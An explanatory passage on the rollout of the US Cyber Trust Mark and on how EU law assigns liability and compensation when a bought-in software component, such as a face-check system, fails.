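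The US has a voluntary label for wireless consumer gadgets, the Cyber Trust Mark, but it has been slow to start. UL Solutions, the company chosen to run it, withdrew in December 2025 after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigated the company's links to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). In April 2026 the FCC (2026) appointed the ioXt Alliance, an industry group, and was still working out how to implement the scheme.

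### Who is liable when a bought-in component fails?

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company that sells the finished product under its own name is responsible for the whole product. From December 2027, it must choose components carefully and report any flaw it finds in one to the component's maker. A vendor that sells an SDK separately in the EU is also a manufacturer and has its own duties.

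Other laws decide who pays compensation. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt a new product liability directive, which treats software as a product. It applies to products that go on sale after that date. Someone harmed by a defective product will be able to claim from its manufacturer, even if a bought-in component caused the defect, and from the component's maker. Each can be liable for the full amount. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable.

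The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. If a fraudster got past the face check and emptied a customer's account, the customer would rely instead on payment law, which generally requires an EU bank to refund unauthorised payments. The bank could then try to recover the money from the face-check vendor, but its chances would depend largely on their contract.
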